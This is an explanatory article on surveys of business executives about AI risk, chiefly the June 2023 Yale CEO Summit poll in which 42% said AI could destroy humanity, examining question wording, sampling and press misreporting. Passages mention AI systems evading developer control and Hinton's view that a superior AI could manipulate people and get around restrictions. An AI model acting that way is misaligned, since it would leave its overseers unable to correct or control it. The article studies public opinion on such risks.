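# Surveys of Business Executives and CEOs on Existential and Catastrophic AI Risk

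## What executive surveys mean by AI risk

In executive surveys on AI risk, consultancies, insurers, universities and conference organisers ask chief executive officers (CEOs) and other senior managers what worries them about artificial intelligence. Most of the questions concern the respondent's own company, such as whether an expensive project will fail, whether customer data will leak, or who pays when an automated decision turns out to be unlawful. A few are about whether AI could wipe out humanity. The best-known figure comes from a June 2023 poll at a Yale University event for CEOs, where 42% answered that AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years.

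Both kinds of answer can produce the same headline, so a reader who sees that executives count AI among their top risks cannot tell from that alone whether the executives fear a failed software project, a data breach or human extinction.

### The background in mid-2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and within months business news covered AI heavily. Sonnenfeld and Tian (2023), writing about the Yale event that Sonnenfeld had convened, counted more than 200 Wall Street Journal headlines about AI in a single month. Companies rushed to adopt the technology, and the trade publication CIO Dive noted at the time that large companies' share prices rose after they announced AI projects.

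Meanwhile, some of the people who had built the technology were voicing alarm. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies systems like ChatGPT, told CNN in May that people should "worry seriously about how we stop these things getting control over us". Egan repeated the remark in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*, CNN's report on the Yale poll. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement whose signers agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

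The signatories of the extinction statement mattered more than its text. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, alongside Hinton and other leading scientists, and the Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. Roose, in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), put the total at more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers. No one from Meta's leadership signed, and CIO Dive found no signer from Amazon.

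The sentence commits a signer to little. It contains no probability, date or particular policy. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it, since a 1% chance of losing everybody would be reason enough to make the problem a priority. Agreement with the sentence is therefore not a forecast, including when survey organisers reuse it as a question, as several have.

About two weeks after the statement, Sonnenfeld polled a different sort of CEO. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei run frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models. California law has since defined a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Very few companies come near that figure. Nearly all the rest are adopters, which buy AI or build on somebody else's model.

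Most of the Yale respondents led companies that had adopted AI. Egan named the heads of Walmart, Coca-Cola, Xerox and Zoom among them, along with CEOs from pharmaceuticals, media and manufacturing. Chief Executive's *At Yale CEO Event Honoring Steven Spielberg, Little Consensus On AI Future* reports that speaker after speaker at the event described how their companies already used AI to serve customers and raise productivity.

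Heads of AI developers and heads of companies that adopt AI differ in what they know and what they are responsible for. The head of a developer sees models before the public does, but also has a financial stake in how powerful people believe those models to be. The head of a supermarket chain knows how AI affects the cost of a call centre, but may know no more than any newspaper reader about whether a future system could escape human control. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts who should deal with the technology's dangers. The experts placed most of the responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies, and judged AI users and the general public the most exposed. There are also too few heads of frontier developers for a survey of them to be worthwhile. Their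 opinions reach the public through statements and interviews, and the percentages of "CEOs" reported in the news describe adopters almost entirely.

### Existential, catastrophic and enterprise risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Few business surveys ask about it, and fewer define it. Gartner, a research and advisory company, did both in *CIOs and AI fears*, which surveyed 114 chief information officers (CIOs), the executives who run a company's computer systems. Respondents read that an existential threat is one that could annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or limit its potential, then rated how concerned they personally were that AI was such a threat to humanity. About 72% chose slight or moderate concern and 19% chose none, which leaves about 9% for anything stronger.

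Even this definition is loose, because it could cover a technology that limits humanity's potential only slightly or temporarily. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, used a tighter wording. They asked an audience at Harvard for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species.

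The same 114 CIOs seemed more or less worried depending on the question. While 9% were more than moderately concerned about an existential threat, 67% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, and 90% had at least some concern about losing control of advanced AI systems, though for 50% that concern was only slight. Accurate quotations from these answers could support either a calm story or an alarming one. Individual words can also mislead. One manufacturing executive, asked to name their biggest personal fear, wrote of the "mass extinction of current jobs".

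Catastrophic risk means harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or huge economic loss, that stops short of extinction. Definitions set different thresholds. California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident involving a frontier model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, through certain kinds of conduct such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading the developer's control. Saeri and colleagues set the threshold at more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If a model evaded its developer's control and killed 60 people, the event would be catastrophic under SB 53 but only "substantial", two steps from the top, on the five-point scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts. Under either definition, financial loss alone can be enough, even if nobody dies.

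For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, for example, the World Economic Forum asked respondents which of 33 global risks was most likely to cause a "material crisis on a global scale" in 2026. One option was "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies". The Forum counts something as a global risk only if it would harm a significant share of the world's population, economic output or natural resources, yet it defines the AI item as any negative consequence of advances in AI for "individuals, businesses, ecosystems and/or economies". Respondents thinking of engineered pandemics and those thinking of unemployment would therefore choose the same option.

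Enterprise risk is a risk to one company's money, operations, legal position or reputation. Most executives who tell a pollster that AI is risky probably mean enterprise risk, because that is what most pollsters ask about. For its yearly Risk Barometer, the German insurer Allianz (2026) asked risk specialists to name up to three of the most important risks for an industry they knew well. The AI option gave implementation challenges, liability exposures and misinformation as examples. AI came second, chosen by 32%. Allianz listed the concerns behind that result as failed systems and errors spreading through automated workflows, then liability and breaches of regulation, then damage to the brand from data breaches or biased decisions, and did not mention human extinction.

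"Risk" can have an even narrower meaning, such as the loss of one kind of revenue. In a 2026 Gartner survey, 28% of CEOs said transactional revenue was the income most at risk from AI. Gartner (2026) explained that AI agents, programs that act on a customer's behalf, could negotiate prices directly and cut out intermediaries who depend on transaction fees.

These meanings are easily confused when survey results are reported elsewhere. According to a picture caption in *Tariffs and AI's downside pose top global risks for business*, Brewer and Handley's CNBC story on the Forum's report, corporate executives and other leaders saw AI's downsides as "a major risk for executives". The Forum had asked about risks to the world, and only 38% of its respondents worked in business.

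### Event polls, commissioned surveys and risk rankings

Who chose the question, and who happened to be there to answer it, depends largely on the kind of survey.

In an event poll, the host of a meeting asks attendees a few questions, usually for an answer on the spot. The poll costs the host almost nothing because the audience is already assembled, and the host decides how much to publish. Sonnenfeld's Chief Executive Leadership Institute at Yale collected answers from 119 CEOs at an online event, which Taylor (2023) mentioned in passing was invitation-only. The institute gave the results exclusively to CNN, which published the percentages. Kestin and Soares published more about their event poll, including every question with its answer options. They also reported that about 180 people attended, 129 answered before the talk, 113 answered after it, and 89 did both.

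A commissioned survey is one that a consultancy, vendor or association pays for and publishes, often with respondents recruited for the purpose. Gartner (2025) is typical. The company surveyed 456 CEOs and other senior executives around the world between June and November 2024, and released some of the results to the press in May 2025. The headline finding was that CEOs considered only 44% of their CIOs "AI-savvy". Commissioned surveys have larger samples than event polls and reach beyond a single guest list. But the publisher usually has advice or software to sell, and that influences which questions it asks. A firm that helps companies adopt AI has good reason to ask about skills, budgets and safeguards, and much less reason to ask about human extinction, because it sells no service related to it.

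In a risk ranking, respondents pick or score the most serious items on a fixed list. Insurers and international organisations tend to run these, and they publish more about their methods than the others do. In October and November 2025, Allianz questioned 3,338 people in 97 countries and territories, including its corporate customers, brokers and trade organisations as well as its own underwriters, claims experts and risk consultants. Its percentages therefore describe risk professionals, some of whom work for Allianz. The Forum's respondents came from universities, governments, charities and international bodies as well as from business. It received 1,564 responses, kept 1,302 after discarding those that were empty, rushed or duplicated, and reports how many people answered each part. The Forum surveys business leaders separately in its Executive Opinion Survey. In the 2025 round, more than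 11,000 of them in 116 economies chose, from 34 risks, the five most likely to threaten their own country over the next two years.

Lists like these allow concern about AI to be compared with concern about war, inflation or floods, which event polls do not. But the rankings are relative. A risk can rise because respondents worry more about it or because they worry less about the others, and respondents who may name only three risks cannot record that a fourth is also grave. Labels can also affect rankings. Allianz listed "new technologies" in 2025, with AI as the example, and changed the label to "artificial intelligence" in 2026, the same year the item rose from tenth place to second.

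In all three kinds of survey, the percentages apply only to the people who answered, not to CEOs in general. A margin of error accounts for chance variation in a random sample, but most of these respondents answered because they had accepted an invitation, belonged to a network, or were interested enough in the subject to reply. The Harvard event shows how much this can skew a result. The audience had come to hear a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something comparable was 50%, while AI researchers who answered a nearly identical question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. In the audience, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Kestin and Soares attribute the gap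 with the researchers partly to who chose to attend. They also note that AI had advanced considerably since the earlier polls and that their respondents were told to assume AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The direction of the bias is easier to guess for that audience than for CEOs, since an executive who sets aside working hours to discuss AI may be unusually frightened of it or unusually eager to make money from it.

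## The Yale CEO Summit poll of June 2023

The 42% figure comes from the 134th CEO Summit, held online on 12 June 2023. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a professor at the Yale School of Management, runs the summits through the Chief Executive Leadership Institute. According to *Katherine Forrest Discusses Potential Guardrails for the Use of Generative AI* (2023), a notice from the law firm Paul, Weiss about a partner who spoke there, the theme was "Genuine Intelligence on Artificial Intelligence: The Reality Behind the Vague Threats, Hopes and Hype". Forrest's panel was titled "Guardrails That Don't Derail: Creativity vs. Catastrophe".

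There seems to be no public description of how the voting worked at the June 2023 summit. The closest account is *The go-to guy for CEOs*, Spark's profile of Sonnenfeld, which describes a summit held in Manhattan in December 2024. Over seven hours, Sonnenfeld showed data, advertisements and film clips, called on individual CEOs to answer questions, and polled the audience throughout. Attendees answered immediately on devices at their seats. The discussion was off the record, but Sonnenfeld reported the poll results on television the next day.

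If the online summit ran in a similar way, the CEOs had little time to think about what each question meant. Their answers might also have depended on whether they voted at the start or straight after a speech. Roger McNamee, an early investor in Facebook, warned the 2023 audience that the industry was using hype to make AI seem inevitable, while the heads of Lazard, Coca-Cola and Panera described what AI was already doing for their companies. Kestin and Soares could check for this effect at their Harvard event because they polled the audience before and after the talk. Yale's published results give one result per question and don't show when the CEOs voted.

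### Who attended and who answered

Reports of the attendance differ. Sonnenfeld and Tian (2023), in *Speculative headlines about artificial intelligence are missing the point*, wrote that 200 top CEOs took part. A week later, Sonnenfeld, Romer and colleagues (2023), in *True believers, profiteers, and curious creators*, wrote that "over 200 major CEOs" attended. The business magazine *Chief Executive* reported more than 250 leaders from business, media, government, academia and entertainment.

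These numbers are compatible if about 50 people on the call were not CEOs. That is plausible, since the attendees included members of Congress, academics and the film director Steven Spielberg. The 119 CEOs who answered the poll would then be about 60% of the CEOs present and a little under half of everyone on the call.

It is less clear who counted as a CEO. *Yale CEO Summit June 2023* (2023), a blog post by someone who had attended two earlier summits and followed this one from outside, lists Steve Case and Jeff Bewkes, the former heads of AOL and Time Warner, among the participants. Sonnenfeld and Tian quote a former head of Dunkin' Donuts. It is not public whether such former executives could vote or whether Yale counted them among the 119. The blog post also lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had signed the extinction statement two weeks earlier. One vote moves a result by less than a percentage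 point, so Altman's would hardly matter, but five or six votes from people who were not running a company would move it by four or five points.

The published results did not show which CEOs held which view, as the technology news site Futurism noted. This prevents comparisons between industries, such as software and retail, but it may also have made the answers more honest. Chief Executive's *At CEO Forum In Washington, Little Support For Trump Economic Policies* describes CEOs at another Sonnenfeld event, in 2025, who were careful about the president's policies when Sonnenfeld called on them and much more critical when they voted anonymously. Similarly, a CEO who had just told the 2023 summit how well AI was working might have admitted in the poll to a fear that would have sounded odd in the speech.

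### The published results

The results came out in parts over about two weeks, first on CNN and then in two opinion articles for Fortune by Sonnenfeld and his co-authors. The head counts below assume that all 119 CEOs answered every question.

| Subject of the question | Published answers | Head count out of 119 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI could destroy humanity | In ten years 34%; in five years 8%; never, and "not worried" 58% | 40, 10 and 69 (or 41, 9 and 69) | Egan |
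| Whether the potential catastrophe is overstated | Overstated 42%; not overstated 58% | 50 and 69 | Egan; Chief Executive differs |
| Whether the potential opportunity is overstated | Overstated 13%; not overstated 87% | 15 and 104 (or 16 and 103) | Egan |
| Whether the CEO's own business invests too little in AI | Too little 71% | 84 or 85 | Sonnenfeld and colleagues |
| Whether generative AI will be more transformative than the internet, the car and other inventions | A majority said no | At least 60 | Sonnenfeld and colleagues |
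| Field that AI will transform most | Healthcare 48%; professional services and IT 35%; media and digital 11% | 57, 42 and 13 | Egan |
| Part of the CEO's own business that AI could transform most | Customer service 31%; staffing and workforce 25% | 37 and 30 | Sonnenfeld and Tian |

If 119 people answered, the 42% who said AI could destroy humanity within five or ten years were 50 people, because 49 would round to 41% and 51 to 43%. The other 58% were 69 people. About 40 of the 50 chose ten years and about 10 chose five. The two groups can be added together because anyone who thinks AI could destroy humanity within five years must also think it could do so within ten. "Within ten years" therefore describes the total better than "in five to ten years", the phrase most reports use. The five-year period ends in June 2028 and the ten-year period in June 2033.

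The head counts for the other questions are less certain, because fewer people may have voted on some of them. Chief Executive's *New Polls Suggest Big-Company CEOs Rethinking Digital Regulation*, about a later online summit with 200 CEOs in the audience, gives one result as 100% "of those voting" without giving the number of voters. Some answers are also missing, since the three named fields leave out 6% of the CEOs and the two named parts of the business leave out 44%, or about 52 people.

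If the same 119 people answered every question, the published totals set a minimum for how far the answers overlapped. At most 16 CEOs called the AI opportunity overstated, so at least 34 of the 50 who thought AI could destroy humanity within ten years did not. At least 84 said their business was investing too little in AI, so at least 15 of the 50 must have said so. The real overlaps could be much higher.

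The answers to the question about earlier inventions don't necessarily contradict the 42%. A CEO who thought AI could end the human species within ten years would surely consider it more important than refrigeration, which was on the list of comparisons, but the 50 CEOs who gave a date and a bare majority of 60 who answered no could be entirely different people. At least one CEO must have held both views only if 70 or more (59%) answered no, and the organisers published no exact figure. The question also asked whether generative AI would be "more transformative than previous seminal technological advancements", so a CEO who thought AI exactly as important as the internet should have answered no.

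### Two accounts of the catastrophe question

The first reports of the poll disagree about whether most of the CEOs took the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously. Egan wrote that 42% thought the potential for catastrophe was overstated, while 58% did not. Chief Executive magazine wrote that the CEOs split on whether AI could have catastrophic implications, "with 42 percent saying yes and 58 percent saying no". In Egan's account, 69 of the 119 CEOs took the risk seriously, compared with 50 in the magazine's.

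A note-taking error could explain the difference. If the question was whether the potential catastrophe was overstated and 42% answered yes, a reporter who noted "catastrophe: 42 yes, 58 no" and later forgot the word "overstated" would write what the magazine printed. This error would be easier to make because 42% had also said that AI could destroy humanity, and the article remarks on the matching 58%. It is harder to imagine, but possible, that CNN added "overstated" to a question that did not contain it. Both outlets agree that the question about opportunity used the word, and someone at CNN could have carried it over.

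Several things favour Egan's version. CNN received the results from Yale. The word "overstated" also makes the questions about opportunity and catastrophe a natural pair, and pollsters often write questions in pairs. According to *Yale CEO Summit June 2023*, the summit's executive summary includes the finding that most CEOs "believe the hype is not overstated". The organisers were therefore evidently thinking about whether claims were overstated, although that finding could be based on the opportunity question alone.

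Everyone who thinks AI could destroy humanity should also think it could have catastrophic implications. Others will fear only a lesser disaster, such as a financial collapse or a terrorist attack with an engineered disease, so more people should say yes to catastrophe than to extinction. Egan's version fits this pattern loosely, with 58% unwilling to call the catastrophe overstated and 42% who thought AI could destroy humanity. In the magazine's version the two shares are equal, which would mean, if respondents were consistent, that none of the 119 CEOs feared a catastrophe short of extinction. However, CEOs voting quickly may have treated the two questions as one.

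One reason to favour the magazine's version is that its author, Chief Executive editor Dan Bigman, was well placed to get it right. His article quotes the speakers at length, and Sonnenfeld is one of the magazine's columnists. The claim also went uncorrected, and the same sentence appears in *At Yale Event Honoring Steven Spielberg, Little Consensus On AI Future*, a reprint the following week in a sister publication, StrategicCIO360. But a reprint adds no new evidence, and an error could have gone unnoticed.

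Egan's version is more likely to be right. The slide or questionnaire that the CEOs saw would settle the matter, because it would show the exact question and its "yes" and "no" options, but neither seems to be public. The organisers' two Fortune articles do not include the result, and none of the five themes that the blog post takes from the executive summary concerns catastrophe or extinction.

Sonnenfeld's later events have been better documented. For the 2025 event in Washington, Chief Executive printed the full text of eight questions and their answer options, with the percentage for each answer. Some of the wording was loaded. One question was whether it was right to use tariffs "to interfere in the peaceful, domestic political events of foreign countries", and 82% answered no. The 2023 questions are not available, so nobody outside the summit can check whether they were loaded too.

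### Combining the two questions

If Egan's version is right, the two results look strange side by side, because 58% said that AI could never destroy humanity and that they were not worried, yet 58% also would not call the potential catastrophe overstated. Yale has not published how many CEOs gave both answers, but the overlap must be at least 58 + 58 − 100 = 16% of respondents, or 69 + 69 − 119 = 19 CEOs.

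The overlap between CEOs who were "not worried" and those who did not call the catastrophe overstated is 19 only if all 50 CEOs who thought AI could destroy humanity also said the danger was not overstated. The overlap grows by one for each of those 50 who called it overstated. If five of them did, perhaps because they thought newspapers exaggerated a real danger, the overlap would be 24 CEOs, or 20%.

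These 19 or more CEOs could have held consistent views. Someone can rule out extinction and still think that AI might cause mass unemployment or help to bring down a power grid, and either could reasonably be called a catastrophe. Whether a risk is "overstated" also depends on what other people are saying about it. Two CEOs with the same view of AI could answer differently if one had been reading alarming articles about extinction and the other had read mostly about chatbots in call centres. The question therefore measures whether the CEOs thought public discussion had gone too far more than how dangerous they thought AI was.

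If the magazine's version is right, the two results are easy to reconcile. The 50 CEOs who answered yes to catastrophic implications could be the same 50 who thought AI could destroy humanity, and the other 69 could have dismissed both.

### What "potential to destroy humanity" asks

The exact wording of the extinction question is not public. Egan wrote that 42% of the CEOs thought AI "has the potential to destroy humanity", and Sonnenfeld and colleagues used "could potentially". Chief Executive wrote that 42% "expected it might". Taylor (2023) used "fear" in the title, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, but "has the potential" in the article.

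Something has the potential to happen if its probability is above zero. A CEO who put the chance at one in a thousand could truthfully choose "ten years", and so could one who thought extinction more likely than not. If all 50 gave it a 1% chance and the other 69 gave it none, the average across the poll would be 0.4%. If the 50 gave it a 50% chance, the average would be 21%. The result would be 42% in both cases, so that figure cannot be converted into an estimate of how likely CEOs think extinction is. The word "expected" also suggests a forecast that the CEOs may never have made.

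"Potential" is ambiguous in another way. Some CEOs may have meant that by 2033 AI will be powerful enough to kill everyone if somebody misuses it or loses control of it, while others may have meant that it might actually do so by then. Nuclear weapons arguably have the potential to destroy humanity today, but most people who would agree with that do not predict a nuclear war in the next ten years. Asking separately when AI might become powerful enough to kill everyone and how likely such a disaster is would have distinguished these views.

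The answer options create a further problem. As Egan reported them, a CEO could choose five years, ten years, or an answer that combined "never" with "not worried". These shares add up to 100%, so any other option either attracted almost nobody or was left out of the published figures. A CEO who thought that AI might destroy humanity in 2050 had no accurate choice, because ten years was too soon and "never" denied the danger altogether. The 58% may therefore include CEOs who took the long-term danger seriously, and the 42% may include some who chose ten years but expected the danger later. Either of these misclassified groups could be the larger one.

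The combined answer also joins a belief about the future with a feeling about it, which usually go together but not always. A CEO might think that AI could destroy humanity but not worry about it, because the chance seems tiny or because the head of a restaurant chain can do nothing about it. Another might rule out extinction and still worry a good deal about AI. Neither could answer accurately, and CEOs who did not know had no suitable answer either. Some of the 80 or so who apparently did not vote may have abstained because they did not know.

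Sonnenfeld's institute has offered more complete answer options on other subjects. At the 2025 event it asked CEOs when they would see results from their investments in American manufacturing, and the options were two dates in 2026, one in 2028, "Well past 2028" (chosen by 10%) and "No results expected" (59%). Without "Well past 2028", that 10% would have had to choose a date they did not believe in or join those who expected no results. The 2023 poll seems to have left out the equivalent option, "later than ten years". Gartner's survey of CIOs avoided this problem by offering degrees of concern, and Kestin and Soares avoided it by asking for a probability.

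### How far the 42% extends

If the 119 CEOs had been a random sample of all CEOs, the 42% figure would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share that gave an answer and n is the number of respondents, which gives 0.089 for p = 0.42 and n = 119. The true share among all CEOs would then probably lie between 33% and 51%, a range that includes an even split between those who thought AI could destroy humanity within ten years and those who said never. For the 8% who chose five years, the margin would be about 5 points, giving a range of 3% to 13%.

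The 119 respondents were not a random sample, and the formula does not adjust for how they came to answer. The invitation list probably had the most influence on who answered. It leaned towards large American companies whose leaders know Sonnenfeld, and the owner of a firm with 40 employees had almost no chance of being invited. The speakers Sonnenfeld and Tian quoted mostly ran large companies such as Allstate, Amgen and Marathon Petroleum, though a few ran smaller ones such as Ethan Allen and AccuWeather.

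The 42% figure is uncertain even as a measure of opinion at the summit, because so many attendees did not vote. If 200 CEOs attended, as the organisers' round number suggests, and all 119 respondents were among them, then 81 gave no answer. If all 81 would have said "never", the share who thought AI could destroy humanity within ten years would fall to 25% (50 of 200). If all 81 would have given a date, it would rise to 66% (131 of 200). Neither extreme is likely, and the true share may well be close to 42%. But attendees could have abstained for many reasons, and no published information narrows the range.

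## How the 42% figure was reported and disputed

CNN published the poll results in the week of the summit, and most other outlets took them from CNN. The main exception was Chief Executive, which covered the summit itself. Most other reports of the 42% figure that June were therefore probably rewordings of CNN's.

### From "potential" to "will"

Egan reported for CNN that 42% of the CEOs said AI "has the potential to destroy humanity". Few later versions were as cautious, though Egan's opening sentence also went further, describing many top business leaders as "seriously worried". The poll did not measure how worried the CEOs were. Only one answer mentioned worry, and it combined "never" with "not worried", so a CEO who chose "ten years" could have been very worried or barely interested.

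Al-Sibai's *42 Percent of CEOs Think AI May Destroy Humanity This Decade* used "may" in the headline and "might" in the text. "Might" leaves out one of the two meanings of "potential", that AI could become powerful enough to kill everyone even if people kept it under control. The headline also moved the deadline from 2033 to around 2030, when "this decade" normally ends. Only the 8% who chose five years gave a date that early.

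Gizmodo's *42% of CEOs Think AI Will Destroy Humanity* opens by saying that 42% of the CEOs think AI "will end humanity within the next decade", which is a different claim from saying that it could. A CEO could have chosen a date while thinking the chance was tiny, but would have to be nearly certain to agree with Gizmodo's sentence. Near-certainty is hard to reconcile with the rest of the poll, since at least 15 of the 50 CEOs who chose a date must have said that their own business was investing too little in AI. Gizmodo's second paragraph uses the phrase "could spell doom", so the headline may just have been careless.

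Other outlets changed who held the view, or what the view was. Torres (2023), in *CEOs*, left the percentage out of the headline and attributed the belief that AI "poses an existential threat" to CEOs in general. Business Today (2023) credited the survey to CNN and wrote that 42% believed AI could "take over humanity", which is a different claim, since a takeover need not kill anyone. The Express Tribune's *42 CEOs think AI might destroy humanity this decade* mistook the percentage for a head count, which should have been about 50, and its subheading referred to a "vast majority" of CEOs. In Entrepreneur's *Industry's Top CEOs Say AI Has The Potential to Destroy Humanity*, the columnist kept the cautious verb but placed the online event in Yale's "hallowed halls" and described the 42% as nearly half of the top business leaders.

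### The organisers' two reactions

In a phone interview for the CNN story, Sonnenfeld called the findings "pretty dark and alarming". About two weeks later, on 28 June, Sonnenfeld and colleagues complained in Fortune that much of the coverage had "seized upon these alarmist concerns", and said the CEOs had expressed a wide range of nuanced views.

The two reactions don't strictly contradict each other, since someone can find a result alarming and still think it got too much space. The co-authors objected to the emphasis on the number but did not withdraw it. They repeated it, with the wording that AI "could potentially destroy humanity within a decade".

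Even so, they had weak grounds for complaining about the emphasis. Yale had given the results to a single news organisation, and Sonnenfeld had supplied the most quotable description of the results, which Taylor, Al-Sibai, Torres and Business Today all reprinted. Yale also seems not to have published the wording of the extinction question, which would have helped reporters describe the answers accurately.

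The evidence for the nuanced views was an article from the previous week, in which Sonnenfeld and Tian quoted or paraphrased about 20 summit participants, most of them on how their companies used AI. The head of Xerox said AI had cut technician visits to customers by over 40%, and the head of Allstate said the insurer used it to price tens of millions of policies and other pieces of business a year. Sonnenfeld and Tian wanted readers to focus on what companies were doing with AI rather than on the cheerleaders or the "Cassandras". But the article does not mention the extinction question, and none of the people it quotes discusses whether AI could destroy humanity. We can't infer from these remarks how the CEOs voted on extinction or why, only that they chose to talk about other subjects in front of their peers.

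### Five camps of opinion

Sonnenfeld also sorted opinion about AI into five camps, first for CNN and then at more length in Fortune.

| Camp | View | Examples from Sonnenfeld and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Euphoric true believers | See the benefits of AI and wave away the dangers | Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta; the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen |
| Commercial profiteers | Rush to make money from AI, often without understanding it | New AI start-ups; some listed AI companies whose share prices had soared |
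| Curious creators | Look for useful applications and think about the consequences later | Business leaders bringing AI into large companies |
| Alarmist activists | Warn loudly about AI and often want strong restrictions | Geoffrey Hinton; Roger McNamee; Sam Altman |
| Global governance advocates | Want shared international rules, because restraint by one country would help its rivals | Senator Richard Blumenthal; the economist Lawrence Summers |

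The camps are the authors' own classification, not a survey result. No published survey question covered which camp the CEOs belonged to, and Yale gave no percentages for the camps. Al-Sibai wrote that Sonnenfeld had divided "the CEOs he surveyed" into the five groups, which makes the camps sound like a survey finding.

The classification also changed between the two versions. Sonnenfeld told CNN that it described business leaders, but the Fortune article applies it to "most A.I. expert voices", and most of the people it names are scientists, investors, politicians and economists. Sonnenfeld described the curious creators to CNN as "naïve believers" who think that whatever can be done should be done. The Fortune article describes them more favorably, as enthusiastic but realistic, though it still compares them to Robert Oppenheimer before the atomic bomb.

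The camps also don't explain the poll's split between 42% and 58%, because an alarmist need not believe that AI could cause extinction. McNamee is in the alarmist camp for warnings about privacy, copyright, disinformation and the cost of running AI models, none of which requires that belief. According to Sonnenfeld and colleagues, some governance advocates consider the idea of extinction absurd and a distraction from job losses. These advocates would presumably have voted "never" alongside the true believers, with whom they disagree about almost everything else. Altman is hard to place because Sonnenfeld and colleagues list him as an alarmist but also treat his company's product, ChatGPT, as a main driver of the commercial craze.

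### Why 42% might have chosen a date

The Entrepreneur columnist took the answers at face value, writing that the CEOs "are not alarmists. They are realists." This view has stronger support than the column gives it. CEOs of large companies constantly make decisions about things they don't personally understand, from currency movements to clinical trials, and good ones learn whose advice to trust. In June 2023 some of the best-qualified people in AI, including the heads of three leading developers, had just signed a warning about extinction, so a CEO could reasonably have concluded that there was some risk. Many of the CEOs were also using AI, and its pace had surprised people. Katherine Forrest, the lawyer and former judge who spoke at the summit, expected it to develop "far faster than anything we have seen before". A CEO who had just praised AI to the summit also had little to gain from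 telling the pollster that it might kill everyone.

The experts disagreed, which made it difficult to rely on them. The day after the summit, at a press event in Paris, LeCun called the idea that AI posed a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous". LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both of whom were now warning about AI. Taylor reported LeCun's remark alongside the poll in Fortune, though LeCun was not responding to it.

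LeCun accepted that machines would eventually outsmart people, though not for many years. He argued that people could still control them, because an AI system would run in a data centre with an off switch, and its makers would not build it if they realised it was unsafe. He called the fear that AI would take over the world "a projection of human nature on machines". He compared the worry to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, when nobody had invented one yet. Engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable.

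Both the off switch and the decision not to build depend on people noticing the danger in time and still being able to act. Hinton doubted this. He told CNN that an AI much smarter than people would be very good at manipulating them and at getting around the restrictions they placed on it. The comparison with turbojets has a similar weakness, because engineers made jets safe partly by studying the ones that failed, and nobody could study an AI failure that killed everyone. LeCun would presumably reply that smaller failures would come first and give enough warning. Much of the disagreement between the two men was about whether they would, and a CEO with no background in AI could have sided with either.

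A less flattering explanation is that the CEOs were repeating the news. The poll took place 13 days after the extinction statement. Hinton had given his warning on CNN in May, and in March more than 1,100 technologists and researchers had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems. Altman had said earlier in the year that the bad case was "lights-out for all of us". Anyone answering quickly would have had these warnings in mind, and the question was worded much like the headlines. On this view, the 42% mostly reflects how much coverage the warnings had received, and would have been much lower a year earlier.

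News coverage may well have shaped the CEOs' answers, but that doesn't make the answers wrong. Most people learn about distant dangers from the news, which in this case largely reported that experts were worried. Coverage also doesn't explain why the other 58% answered "never", since they had presumably seen the same headlines.

The answers may also have meant very little because the CEOs risked nothing by giving them. Chief Executive described the polling at a 2025 Yale event as informal and anonymous, and the 2023 poll was probably similar. A CEO who chose "ten years" did not have to give a reason or a probability, or promise to do anything, and no one would hold them to the answer in 2033. Anonymity can make people more honest, as it seems to have done on tariffs, but it also lets them answer carelessly or for effect. CEOs have much less reason to think hard about extinction than about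 tariffs, which affect this year's profits.

Gizmodo similarly mocked the CEOs who expected AI to destroy humanity as "the ones hiring it", citing IBM's plan to slow hiring for jobs that AI could do. The argument is that the CEOs would have behaved differently if they had meant their answers. But few of them had the power to decide whether AI destroys humanity, though the article treats them as if they did. If the head of Coca-Cola stopped using AI to make advertisements, for example, that would not slow the development of more capable models.

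The most cynical explanation is that talk of extinction is advertising, because it makes AI seem extraordinarily powerful and so attracts attention and investment to the companies that make it. Sonnenfeld and colleagues raised this suspicion about Altman and other industry figures. They also noted that their own summit had received far more coverage for the CEOs' alarm than for how companies were using AI.

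The claim that the CEOs were promoting AI fails to explain their answers, because most of them bought AI rather than selling it. Walmart used it for supply chain forecasting and eBay used it to catch counterfeit goods, and neither had an obvious reason to make its suppliers' products sound terrifying. Some sellers did attend, including the founder of Medidata, which makes AI software for clinical trials, and one published list of participants included Altman. But even if ten of the 119 respondents sold AI and all ten chose a date to promote it, 40 of the remaining 109 CEOs, or 37%, would still have chosen a date. Companies that only used AI could also gain from promoting it, since investors liked AI announcements, but an unattributed vote in a poll would not raise a share price. Meta, which was developing frontier AI, employed LeCun, one of the loudest critics of the idea that AI could destroy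 humanity.

Hype could also have affected the poll by influencing the CEOs, whom McNamee warned at the summit to be wary of it. If some of the warnings about extinction were hype and the CEOs believed them, the sellers' motives would have influenced the result even if no respondent was trying to sell anything. This explanation also attributes the result to the news, but adds a suspicion that some of the news came from sellers' hype.

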